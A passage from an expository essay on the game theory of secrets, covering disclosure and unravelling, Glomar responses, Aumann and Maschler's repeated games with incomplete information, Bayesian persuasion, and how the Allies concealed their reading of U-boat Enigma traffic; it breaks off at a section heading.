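Outside card games, agents are not given the odds. Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who thinks most opponents are timid may commit to driving straight before she learns more. If her opponent reasons the same way, they crash. If she waits to see what he does, she can avoid the crash, but he can exploit her caution by committing first.

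Yudkowsky answers that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because she can decide in advance how to respond to it. Soto agrees but points out that she makes that decision using the beliefs she has at the time, which may be poor. He doubts that there is a rule every agent could use, whatever her beliefs, to decide which information she should let affect her choice. His argument has little force in Garrabrant's game, where the odds are part of the rules, but it is much stronger in a conflict between strangers, who may start from different beliefs and commit to incompatible policies.

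### What B has to know about A

A gains from a policy of silence only if B's estimate depends on that policy. Suppose B will state the same probability $s$ after silence, whatever A would have done with the other card. If A hides Low, she then loses $s^2$ without reducing her loss when she holds High. She should therefore show Low, even if she is choosing her policy in advance.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose B has correctly worked out A's policy with probability $k$, and otherwise states $s$ after silence. Never showing then beats always showing Low if

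$$\frac{k}{4}+(1-k)s^2<\frac{k}{2}+\frac{(1-k)s^2}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad k>\frac{2s^2}{1+2s^2}.$$

If B hasn't worked out her policy and assumes people never show cards, $s$ is one half and $k$ has to be above a third. If he instead assumes people always show Low, $s$ is 1 and $k$ has to be above two-thirds.

Garrabrant's rules make B an excellent judge of A's reasoning, so A's policy meets either threshold. It probably wouldn't if A and B were strangers in a laboratory, because B would have to rely on what people usually do. A has no more influence over that than one worker has over what employers think of a degree, so she could show Low without raising B's estimate in the world where she drew High.

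Even if B predicts well, it is hard to state exactly how his estimate depends on A's choice. A has to suppose that her way of deciding leads to a different act than it actually does, and then ask what B would have predicted. Wei Dai left open how to handle such suppositions. Schwarz objects that functional decision theorists have to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and that nobody has a good account of how to do that.

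He also suggests that a simpler way to make agents resist blackmail is to change what they care about. A proud victim who would rather be ruined than pay can refuse by ordinary reasoning. The same approach works in the card game. Suppose it costs A an extra $c$ dollars to show a card, either because she hates to reveal anything or because she has signed a contract that penalizes her for showing it. Nesov describes such a contract for the mugging, with a $1,000 penalty for refusing to pay.

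If $c$ is more than 25 cents and B expects silence, A prefers to hide Low, so never showing becomes an equilibrium. If $c$ is less than a dollar, there is still a bad equilibrium in which B expects her to show Low. Silence would then cost her a dollar, so she would rather pay $c$. If $c$ is more than a dollar, she never shows the card, whatever B expects. She then gets the benefit of the better policy without updateless reasoning and never pays the penalty, but B has to know about the penalty, or about her pride.

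### How silence unravels

Economists had studied the choice to show or hide evidence long before Garrabrant's game. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed why it can be impossible to keep a secret by saying nothing. This result is called unravelling.

Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, in equal numbers, and can prove the quality for free. Buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay 3 for every good. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by proving it. The unproven goods would then be 1s, 2s and 3s, so buyers would pay only 2 for them, and sellers with a 3 would prove theirs. Buyers would cut their price again, to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would prove theirs too. In the end, only sellers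 with a 1 stay silent, and buyers know that any unproven good is a 1.

In the card game, Low is the card A wants B to know about, and High is the worst card. If players with Low show it and B takes silence as proof of High, B learns the card whether or not A shows it, and the unravelling takes a single step.

Unravelling doesn't hurt the sellers as a group, who receive 3 on average whether they all disclose or all stay silent. Sellers with poor goods do lose, because buyers identify them even though they reveal nothing. But a seller who chose a policy before learning the quality of her goods would have no reason to prefer silence. A does have a reason, because her losses rise with the square of B's estimate.

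The result requires that proof be free, or nearly so, and that buyers know a silent seller could have proved the quality of her goods. If A sometimes has an honest excuse for not showing her card, silence is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a chance $n$ that she can't show it, whichever card she has, and B can't tell when that happens. If she shows Low whenever she can, his estimate after silence is $1/(1+n)$. If $n$ is 20 per cent, that estimate is 83 per cent instead of 100, and her average loss falls from 50 cents to about 42. She needs no commitment for this, because she is already making her best choice with each card.

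Buyers also have to reason about the sellers who stay silent, which is something that experiments can test.

### How people interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on what they were told. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the unravelling stopped partway. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on what she expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

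The senders' behaviour makes sense if receivers are this trusting. In the example with five levels of quality, suppose buyers pay 2 for an unproven good when they should pay 1. Sellers with a 1 then gain by staying silent, and sellers with a 2 have no reason to reveal it.

A trusting observer also changes the best policy in the card game. If A shows Low and hides High, and B states only $s$ after silence, her average loss is $s^2/2$, which is less than the 25 cents she would lose by never showing the card if $s$ is below about 71 per cent. Never showing the card protects her against an observer who reasons well, but she does better to show good news and hide bad when the observer underestimates what silence means, at least until he learns from feedback.

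Some evidence suggested instead that observers punish silence too harshly. John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, reported seven experiments on people who choose to withhold personal information. Observers judged them negatively and trusted them less, which the hiders didn't expect. The effect appeared when people had chosen to hide the information, which fits the idea that an honest excuse weakens the evidence. But the paper's main result failed to replicate when Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested it for *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, which used samples 3.5 times as large as the originals on average. The replication covered only one result, so it doesn't refute all seven experiments, but it leaves little reason to think that observers generally punish silence too harshly.

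An article on VoxEU about such experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. If customers worked this out on their own, a company with a poor product could gain nothing by not disclosing its quality.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Some organisations manage to follow a policy of silence. In 1974 the Central Intelligence Agency used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later requested records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any such records existed. American lawyers still call this kind of reply a Glomar response.

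Refusing to confirm or deny works only if the agency also does it when it has nothing to hide. Suppose the records exist for half of all sensitive requests, and officials say "no records" in 80 per cent of the cases where there are none. By the formula from the card game, a refusal then means an 83 per cent chance that the records exist. If officials never say "no records", the chance stays at 50 per cent. So they have to refuse even when a truthful denial would end an embarrassing rumour, just as A has to hide a Low card. Garrabrant, too, concludes from his game that people are wrong to assume that only someone with an important secret would answer this way.

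An agency can keep to the policy more easily than A can because it answers many requests, and one convenient denial could weaken its refusals in other cases. It can also give its officials a written rule to follow. Part of the burden falls on the public, as it did on B, because someone who asks about an operation that never took place can't learn that it didn't.

The policy also cannot lower anyone's suspicions. Newspapers had already reported the Glomar Explorer's mission by the time the CIA refused to discuss it.

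## Using a secret repeatedly against an opponent who watches

An official who always refuses to comment reveals nothing, but she also gets no benefit from what she knows. People who hold a secret usually want to act on it, often many times, against an opponent who can see what they do. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of a secret to use in such cases in a series of reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968.

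The agency was interested in gradual disarmament. Neither side could tell what an agreement would be worth to it, because neither was sure what weapons the other had or could build. Aumann finally published the reports, which he had written with Maschler and Richard Stearns, in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). Sorin, in a review with the same title as the book, recalls that researchers often quoted the reports even though copies were very hard to find.

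In the basic model, chance picks one of two payoff tables, with odds that both players know, and only one player learns which. The same table stays in force for many rounds. In each round, the informed player chooses a row while her opponent chooses a column, and he owes her the amount in the cell where they meet. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Both players see the row and the column, but the opponent doesn't see the payment. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, point out that if he did, he could quickly work out which table was in force. The players care about the average payment per round over a long run.

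The table in use is the informed player's type, and each row she chooses may help her opponent infer it. In the next three games, the two tables are equally likely at the start.

### A secret worth hiding

Suppose only one of two depots holds supplies, and a raider knows which. Each night she visits one depot and a guard watches one. She gains 1 if she visits the full depot while he is at the empty one. He learns where she went, but not whether she found anything.

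| Table and her choice | Guard goes south | Guard goes north |
|---|---|---|
| A (supplies in the north), she visits north | 1 | 0 |
| A (supplies in the north), she visits south | 0 | 0 |
| B (supplies in the south), she visits north | 0 | 0 |
| B (supplies in the south), she visits south | 0 | 1 |

If she goes straight to the full depot, the guard has an even chance of being at the wrong one, so she gains 1/2 on average. From the next night on, he guards that depot, and she gains nothing more.

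If she ignores her secret and tosses a coin every night, she visits the full depot half the time, and the guard is elsewhere on half of those nights. That earns her an average of 1/4 a night for as long as the game lasts. Both policies have earned 1/2 after two nights, and ignoring the secret is better in any longer game, earning 25 over 100 nights.

To hide her secret, the raider has to spend half her nights at a depot she knows is empty. She can't avoid this by always visiting the north depot. Her visits would then reveal nothing about where the supplies are, but the guard would stay in the north.

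If both players know which night is the last, she can do slightly better by tossing a coin until then and using her secret that night, when the guard has no time left to respond. This earns $(n+1)/4$ over $n$ nights, so the extra gain per night quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

### A secret worth using openly

If every payoff in the depot tables changes sign, each table has one cell in which the informed player loses 1, and she gets 0 everywhere else. If she always chooses the row without the loss, south in table A and north in table B, she gets 0 whatever her opponent does, which is the highest payoff in either table. If she ignored her secret, she would lose 1/4 a round on average.

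Her opponent learns the table from her first choice, but he can't use the knowledge. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives an even simpler case, in which one row gives her 1 and the other gives her 0, whatever column the opponent picks. The informed player gets 1 a round by using her secret and only 1/2 by ignoring it. Revealing a secret hurts her only if knowing it gives her opponent a better reply.

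### A secret worth using in part

In a game that Gilpin and Sandholm credit to Shmuel Zamir, the opponent has three columns.

| Table and her choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player ignores her secret, her opponent can choose Right every time. If the two tables are equally likely, both rows then give her 0 on average. If she completely reveals which table is in play, he chooses Middle against table A and Left against table B, and she gets 0 again.

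She can do better by picking her row at random before the first round. If the table is A, she picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. If it is B, she picks Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4. She then plays that row in every round.

An opponent who knows this policy and sees Top will put the chance of table A at

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}=\frac34.$$

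Against Top, he then loses an average of 3 by playing Left, 1 by playing Middle and 1 by playing Right. If he sees Bottom, he puts the chance of table A at 1/4, and his average losses from Left and Middle swap. In either case he loses at least 1 a round on average, so she earns 1, whereas she earned nothing by either hiding or revealing her secret.

She has to reveal neither too much nor too little. The opponent loses little by playing Right when he is very unsure of the table, and by playing Left or Middle when he is nearly certain of it. The lottery leaves him somewhere between very unsure and nearly certain, where no column keeps his losses small.

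| Chance that she picks the row favoured in the actual table | Opponent's belief in the more likely table | Her payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 75% | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

She must also hold the lottery only once. If she drew a new row in every round, she would play Top about three times in four under table A and once in four under table B. After ten rounds with seven Tops and three Bottoms, the odds in favour of table A would already be 81 to 1.

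### The rule for how much to reveal

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all these games. Let $p$ be the opponent's probability that table A is in force, and let $u(p)$ be what the informed player can earn per round if she ignores her secret from then on. This is the value of the game played with the average of the two tables, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, where the value is the most she can guarantee herself. According to the theorem, the long-run value of the repeated game is $\operatorname{cav}u$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. A function is concave if no straight line between two points on its graph passes above the graph.

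On a graph of $u(p)$ against the opponent's belief $p$, which runs from 0 to 1, $\operatorname{cav}u$ is the height of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph from one end to the other.

In the depot game, the graph of $u(p)=p(1-p)$ is a smooth hill that peaks at 1/4 when the odds are even. The string lies on the hill for its whole length, so the raider can't do better than hide the secret. With minus signs in the table, the hill becomes a valley. The string then touches the graph only at the two ends, where the opponent knows for certain which table is in use, and runs straight between them at height 0. In the three-column game, the graph is shaped like an M, with peaks of height 1 at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$ and a dip to 0 between them. The string crosses the dip at height 1.

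So the informed player should hide her secret if the string touches the graph at the opponent's current belief. If the string is above the graph there, she should use a lottery that moves his belief to one of the nearest points on either side where the string touches the graph.

She can always find such a lottery. Suppose she wants to send each signal $s$ with overall probability $\lambda_s$ and leave her opponent believing that the table is A with probability $p_s$. His beliefs must average to his prior, so $\sum_s\lambda_s p_s=p$. The splitting lemma in the reports shows that this is the only restriction. She should send signal $s$ with probability $\lambda_s p_s/p$ when the table is A and $\lambda_s(1-p_s)/(1-p)$ when it is B. If table A starts with a 40 per cent chance in the three-column game, she should pick Top with probability 0.5625 under A and 0.125 under B. Her opponent's belief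 again moves to 3/4 or 1/4, and she still earns 1 a round. If table A starts with only a 10 per cent chance, she should reveal nothing and earn 0.4, because the string touches the graph there.

Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* proves that she can't do better than the string. She gains from her secret in a given round only if her choice depends on the table, and her opponent's belief then moves by a corresponding amount. His belief has to stay between 0 and 1 and can't drift in a direction he could predict, so in the long run it settles down. From then on she is hardly using her secret, so she earns about $u$ at whatever belief he has reached. The possible final beliefs average out at the prior, and the string marks the highest average of $u$ that any such set of beliefs can give.

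The proof also gives a limit for games of $n$ rounds. For each table, the expected squares of the changes in the opponent's belief add up to at most $p(1-p)$ over the whole game. If she spreads the changes evenly, each is of the order of $1/\sqrt n$. Let $M$ be the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs, and let $v_n(p)$ be the value per round of the $n$-round game. Then with two tables

$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)\;\le\;v_n(p)\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

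At even odds the last term is $M/\sqrt n$, so the depot game is worth between 0.25 and 0.35 a night over 100 nights, and at most 0.26 a night over 10,000. Renault adds that the value per round never rises as the game gets longer, since an opponent with more time can make more use of what he learns.

### Why the informed player need not bind herself

Unlike the player in the card game, who needed a way to commit to hiding her card, the raider doesn't need a way to commit, at least in a long game, because the guard has a defence that works whatever the raider's policy is.

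He doesn't know her policy, so he can't use Bayes' rule and instead keeps running averages of what he would owe per night if the supplies were in the north and if they were in the south. He tries to hold both at or below 1/4. If only the northern average is too high, he goes north, and if only the southern one is, he goes south. If both are too high, he weights each table in proportion to how far its average exceeds 1/4, then plays as he would in the game with the weighted average table. David Blackwell showed in 1956 that a player can keep several averages within limits in this way, and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1975 that the method is optimal for the uninformed player in Aumann and Maschler's game.

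Suppose the supplies are in the north and the raider secretly stops tossing coins and goes north every night. The northern average rises whenever the guard is in the south. Once it passes 1/4, the guard goes north until it falls again, so the raider still averages no more than about 1/4 and gains nothing lasting by no longer hiding what she knows.

The three-column game works in a similar way. Suppose the opponent responds to Top by mixing Middle and Right equally, and to Bottom by mixing Left and Right equally. The informed player then earns 1 on average with either row, whichever table is in force, so she has no reason to cheat in the lottery. If the table is B and the lottery gave her Top, she might later be tempted to switch to Bottom, which would earn her 3 for a round. But her opponent would see the switch and could change his play in later rounds.

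So in a long zero-sum conflict, even an agent that chooses one act at a time gains no lasting advantage by abandoning the best policy. The card game was different because the other player had no later rounds in which to respond.

### Persuasion by a sender who can commit

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used the same construction in 2011 for a different problem, which they called Bayesian persuasion. A sender chooses a rule for what she will report in each state of the world, and a receiver who knows the rule reads the report and acts. The sender takes no other action, and they interact only once. The graph now shows the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on belief $p$, instead of $u(p)$, and the best rule again gives her a payoff equal to the height of the string.

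In a version of Tomala's example, an adviser wants a client to make an investment, whether or not it is good for him. A good investment gains him 5 and a bad one loses him 10, and the two are equally likely. He gets 0 if he declines. He invests only if the chance that it is good is at least two-thirds. (Tomala's table gives the client 1 for declining, which would raise this to 11/15, but the published answer fits a payoff of 0.)

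If the adviser says nothing, the client declines. If she always reports the truth, he invests half the time. Her best rule is to recommend every good investment and half of the bad ones. A recommended investment then has a two-thirds chance of being good, which is just enough to persuade him, so he invests three-quarters of the time.

Like the broker who bid for house buyers, the adviser has to commit to her rule, because she would rather recommend a bad investment than not. In Tomala's example, the only equilibrium without commitment has uninformative reports and an investor who never invests. A sender who can't commit has to be indifferent between all the reports she might send in a given state, and the adviser never is.

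The broker faced a problem of this kind, with each bid's direct payoff included in the graph. His best policy moved the sellers' belief to either 60 per cent or 0, two points where the string touches the graph. The rule also explains why hiding was the better policy in the card game. The player's loss rose with the square of the other player's estimate, so the graph of her payoff was concave and the string lay on it everywhere.

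### Two observers at once

A secret is harder to manage if several opponents are watching. Pahl (2024), in *Information spillover in multiple zero-sum games*, gives the example of the United States negotiating with Russia and Iran, where it might want to hide the exact size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position. It can't easily do both if each country sees how it deals with the other.

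Pahl has the informed player play the depot game against one opponent and the three-column game against another. The same secret determines the table in both games, and everyone sees every action. Played separately, the games would earn her 1/4 and 1, or 1.25 in total. But the lottery that earns her 1 in the three-column game also moves the guard's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, where the depot game is worth only 3/16. Her total is therefore 1.1875, the most she can guarantee.

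She may still get the full 1.25, because the three-column game has another equilibrium in which she reveals nothing. She plays Top in every round while her opponent alternates between Right and Middle. She gets 2 and 0 under table A, and −2 and 4 under table B, so she averages 1 either way. If he departs from the pattern, she goes back to her lottery, and if she departs from it, he goes back to his defence. The guard learns nothing from her play, so she can toss coins in the depot game as before.

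However, she can't force her opponent to follow the pattern. He loses 1 a round either way, so he has no reason to follow it or refuse. Pahl finds that the combined game has equilibria worth every amount from 1.1875 to 1.25.

In other combinations she can't avoid the loss. Suppose that in the game against the other opponent, the secret determines which row gives her 1 and which gives her −1, and his choice makes no difference. She then wants to use her secret fully against him and hide it from the guard. The games would again be worth 1.25 if played separately, but together they are worth exactly 1 in every equilibrium, because she takes the 1 and gives up the depot. Private channels would solve the problem because the guard couldn't see the other game and learn from it.

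### Impatience, other payoffs and shared interests

The theorem assumes that a round far in the future matters as much as the next one. Suppose instead that each night in the depot game counts $\delta$ times as much as the night before. Using the secret at once is still worth 1/2, while ignoring it is worth $\tfrac14/(1-\delta)$, so ignoring it is better only if $\delta$ is more than 1/2. A raider who may have to leave town tomorrow has less reason to hide what she knows. As the players become more patient, the value per round approaches the same $\operatorname{cav}u$.

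Aumann and Maschler defended the long-run average partly by arguing that players often don't know how long a conflict will last. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, studied other payoffs that depend only on the long run. For example, an investor may care about how much profits fluctuate as well as their average, and a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. They proved that the most the informed player can guarantee is still $\operatorname{cav}u$, and that she can guarantee it by revealing information once, at the start.

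But her opponent may be unable to hold her to that amount. In one of their examples, she can guarantee only 1/4, but if he fixes any policy in advance, she has a reply that earns her about 1/2 or more. The payoff depends on whether each player makes a certain move infinitely often, and she does well by waiting until she can tell which habit he has settled into before using her secret. The game has no value in the technical sense, because the result depends on which player has to fix a policy without knowing the other's. When the payoff is a long-run average, the opponent's running accounts protect him against every policy. For the more general games, Castellon Koltun and colleagues could construct a defence for him only by assuming that he knows her policy.

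A similar gap can occur when both players have secrets. Renault describes a game by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which one player can guarantee herself a payoff of no more than −1/4, and the other can't hold her below 0. Each would like the other to reveal information first. Games with a fixed number of rounds do have a value, which converges as the number of rounds grows.

If the players' interests partly coincide, revealing a secret can help both of them. In a simple example from Tomala, the right action earns them 1 each in one state and 3 each in the other, so the informed player tells the other which state it is. When their interests are mixed, they need an agreement. The informed player signals something about the table, then both follow a fixed pattern of play, and each punishes the other for leaving it. As with the adviser, she must have no reason to send a different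 signal. Sorin notes that some mutually beneficial agreements fail this kind of test, because one side could cheat and the other knows it. Whether every such game has an equilibrium remained open for decades. Sorin proved in 1983 that games with two tables always have one, and Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk proved the general case in 1995.

Even in the zero-sum case, finding the best lottery can take a lot of computation. Gilpin and Sandholm wrote the first algorithm for it. It lays a grid over the possible beliefs, calculates $u$ at each point, and finds the mixture of points with the highest average. With two tables and steps of 0.01, the grid has 101 points, but with five tables it has about 4.6 million. Their method gives an approximation, and no method that works only with fractions can always be exact, because some games have a best lottery with irrational probabilities.

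### When the opponent sees only part of what happens

So far the opponent has seen every action, which means the informed player can avoid revealing her secret only by not using it. Aumann and Maschler also allowed him to see only a signal that depends on what happened. Sorin points out that she may then be able to use the secret without revealing it, as long as each signal is as likely under one table as under the other. The theorem still holds if $u(p)$ is redefined as the most she can earn with policies that don't reveal the secret.

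If the guard never found out where the raider had been, she could go to the full depot every night and earn 1/2 each time. But even a small leak spoils this in the long run. Suppose he has a 1% chance of finding out each night. If she uses her secret freely, she earns 1/2 a night until the first time he finds out, and nothing afterwards. Tossing a coin still earns her 1/4 a night, and it becomes the better policy after about 160 nights, instead of after two when he finds out every night. She would do better still with another reason to be at the full depot, one the guard would find equally believable wherever the supplies were. A commander who reads the enemy's messages has to look for the same kind of cover.

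## The Allies and the broken Enigma code, 1942 to 1945

During the Second World War, the Allies read many of the radio messages between German submarines, the U-boats, and their headquarters. Acting on these messages could reveal that the Allies were reading them, because the Germans could count their losses and change their codes. Allied commanders had more choices than the raider in the depot game, who could hide her secret only by going to the wrong depot half the time. They could move their own ships out of danger, attack the U-boats, arrange some other explanation for an attack, or do nothing.

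### Reading the U-boats' messages

The Germans encrypted most of their military radio traffic on Enigma machines, which used rotating wheels to replace each letter of a message with another. They changed the machines' settings every day, so British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to keep working out new ones. The codebreakers often guessed a phrase that a routine weather report was likely to contain, then used electromechanical machines to rule out settings that could not have turned that phrase into the intercepted text. The translated messages went to the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, and officers there decided how to respond.

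The codebreakers began to read U-boat traffic in the spring of 1941, after the British captured a U-boat with its Enigma machine and codebooks. They lost access in February 1942, when the Germans changed their system, and regained it that December. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, calculates that about a third of the messages they decrypted from then until the end of the war gave a U-boat's position, typically to within a square 11 kilometres across. The main alternative, taking bearings on a radio signal, located a U-boat only to within an area about 100 miles (160 kilometres) square.

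The least conspicuous way to use decrypted U-boat positions was to send convoys, groups of merchant ships with naval escorts, around them. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, cites an estimate that such decrypts saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941. (Ultra was the name for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers.) An attack on a U-boat at a remote meeting point was much more suspicious, because German headquarters had ordered the boat there by radio and few others knew the location.

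### Giving the enemy another explanation

An Admiralty directive prohibited any tactical operation that might make the enemy suspicious and so endanger the source. In some cases commanders acted on a decrypt only if an aircraft or a precise radio bearing had also located the U-boat. Officials at Bletchley sometimes told the Admiralty to credit air reconnaissance when it spoke to the press. The British also spread a rumour that they had a new radar that could detect U-boats at very long range. According to Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, Churchill called the decrypts "Boniface" so that an enemy who came across the name would imagine a single very good spy.

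Cover stories like these change what an action reveals without changing the action. Suppose German headquarters thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Allies are reading its messages. The chance of an attack at a remote meeting point is 50 per cent if they are and 5 per cent if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, an attack raises headquarters' estimate from 10 per cent to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or 53 per cent. Suppose instead that headquarters has heard the rumour and thinks there is also a 30 per cent chance that the Allies are using a long-range radar instead, which would make an attack just as likely as reading the messages would. An attack then raises its estimate that the Allies are reading its messages only to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.03), or 22 per cent, because the radar is a more likely explanation.

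A reconnaissance aircraft can hide the fact that an attack relied on decrypted messages, because the U-boat's crew can see the aircraft, report it, and attribute a later attack to the sighting. But if aircraft kept appearing over remote meeting points and rarely anywhere else, a careful observer would wonder how the Allies knew to send them there. This kind of cover therefore works best when ordinary patrols are common enough for a sighting to look like luck.

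The Allies could use the secret heavily when they had good cover. They also read messages about the ships supplying Axis forces in North Africa. In a 1945 report, R. H. Humphreys, a senior officer at Bletchley, wrote that Allied forces attacked these ships only if there was clearly a second source. Even so, according to Hinsley, they sank 45 per cent of the cargo that sailed in October 1942. The historian Ralph Bennett, who had worked at Bletchley, still wondered why they hadn't sunk more tankers, and thought the most likely reason was the need to protect the source.

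It is unclear how often commanders gave up an attack for lack of cover, and Oehlen knows of no systematic account. In one documented case from 1944, after a series of successful attacks, the head of the Royal Navy, Andrew Cunningham, advised suspending operations against U-boats.

### What the Germans concluded

The Germans became suspicious, especially after successful attacks on U-boats, and held several inquiries, all of which concluded that Enigma was secure. Investigators knew that codebreaking was possible in principle but thought it would take too long to be useful. They also had some decrypted Allied messages, which gave only approximate U-boat positions, and inferred that the Allies were relying on radio bearings.

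The change of system in February 1942 reassured the Germans further, because they saw no immediate difference in results. But this was a poor test, since the U-boats spent much of that year off the American coast, so headquarters couldn't easily compare how often convoys escaped them before and after the change.

The German navy revealed its own codebreaking to the enemy, the mistake that the British were trying to avoid. Until June 1943 the navy was reading many of the orders that rerouted Allied convoys, as Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles recount in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (1977). According to Deutsch, U-boat headquarters then sent its boats a signal disclosing that some information came from decrypted British messages. The British read the signal and replaced their ciphers.

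Some U-boat captains may have concluded for themselves that using the radio was dangerous. Oehlen finds that the more successful half reported their positions on about 4 per cent of days early in their careers and 3 per cent after 300 days on patrol, while the others didn't change. The trend is only weakly significant, and experienced captains might have had other reasons to use the radio less. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, learned that the code had been broken about three decades after the war. He said he had been afraid of this "time and again", but that his experts had always found another explanation.

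### When to risk a secret

An agent who may lose a secret by using it has to decide which occasions are worth the risk. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this as a problem for a single agent, with broken codes, spies and new weapons among his examples of such secrets. The agent knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones, and the best policy is to use the secret whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold.

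Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in an opponent's computers. Let $P$ be the chance that the secret survives a year in which the agent doesn't use it, and $S$ the chance that it survives a year in which she does. A payoff next year counts $w$ times as much as one today. If she uses the secret whenever the stakes $s$ are at least $T$, and gains $G(T)$ on average when she does, the secret is worth

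$$V=\frac{\Pr(s\ge T)\,G(T)}{1-wP+\Pr(s\ge T)\,w(P-S)}.$$

Suppose a die roll from 1 to 6 sets each year's stakes, $w$ is 0.9 and $P$ is 0.8. If using the secret nearly always exposes it, with $S$ at 0.1, she should wait for a roll of 3 or more, and the secret is worth 4.29. If using it adds no risk, with $S$ also at 0.8, she should use it every year, and the secret is worth 12.50. She should use a secret at once if it is unlikely to last anyway, and be most patient when a few occasions matter far more than the rest.

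Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent who follows a threshold rule behaves predictably on ordinary occasions and saves the surprise for an important one, so a long record without surprises is poor evidence of safety.

### Adding an enemy who draws conclusions

In Axelrod's model, the opponent doesn't reason about what he sees. Oehlen adds an opponent who does, in a two-period game. Aumann and Maschler's rule for how much of a secret to use came from games where the opponent, in the basic version, sees every move, whereas here he sees only a noisy result.

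In each period the Allies choose an effort $s$, such as the number of ships they try to save or of U-boats they try to sink. Their payoff is

$$s-\frac{s^2}{2\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is $\theta_H$ if they can read the code and a smaller number, $\theta_L$, if they can't. Considering one period alone, they would choose $s=\theta$ and get $\theta/2$.

After the first period the Germans see $z=s+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\phi/2$ and $\phi/2$. They can then pay for a new cipher system, which reduces $\theta_H$ to $\theta_L$ in the second period. Oehlen assumes the price is too high on their initial suspicion alone, but worth paying if they are certain.

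Allies who can't read the code choose $\theta_L$, so they never produce a result above $\theta_L+\phi/2$. Any higher result proves that the Allies are reading the code. If both types of Allies could have produced a result, it is equally likely from each, so the Germans' belief stays at the prior. The Germans therefore upgrade only when the result is above $\theta_L+\phi/2$.

Within the relevant range, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of crossing that line by $1/\phi$. Crossing it costs the Allies $\tfrac12(\theta_H-\theta_L)$ in the second period, which counts $\beta$ times as much as the first. At the best effort, the gain from trying slightly harder equals this expected cost:

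$$1-\frac{s}{\theta_H}=\frac{\beta(\theta_H-\theta_L)}{2\phi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\theta_H\left[1-\frac{\beta(\theta_H-\theta_L)}{2\phi}\right].$$

Restraint is the amount by which this falls short of $\theta_H$. The table takes $\theta_H=4$ and $\theta_L=2$, and starts from $\phi=4$ and $\beta=1$.

| Situation | Allied effort | Chance that the Germans upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Allies ignore what their results reveal | 4 | 50% |
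| Allies take it into account | 3 | 25% |
| The same, with twice as much noise | 3.5 | 19% |
| The same, with the future counting half as much | 3.5 | 38% |
| The same, with later successes worth 20% more | 2.56 | 14% |

When the Allies first reduce their effort, from 4 to 3, they give up only 0.125 in the first period and halve the chance of losing the code.

Oehlen draws three predictions from the formula. The Allies should have held back more in attacking U-boats than in rerouting ships, because U-boat losses were a less noisy signal than the number of ships that escaped. German headquarters knew how many U-boats it had and where they were, but much less about merchant shipping. The Allies should also have held back less near the end of the war, when the code had less future value. Finally, the British should have been more cautious than the Americans, because Britain depended more on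 Atlantic supplies.

In this model, the Allies hold back even when they choose act by act, without committing in advance, because they will want the secret again in the second period. A promise to hold back further wouldn't help, since the Germans' cut-off depends on what Allies without the secret would do. A policy chosen before the Allies knew whether they could break the code could do slightly better. It would have them try a little too hard if they failed to break it, so that good results would be weaker evidence of a broken code. In the example, this gains only about 0.005 on average.

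The evenly spread noise makes the algebra easy, but it also means that a result either settles whether the code is broken or gives the Germans no evidence. With more realistic noise, each good Allied result would raise German suspicions a little.

### What happened after a U-boat gave away its position

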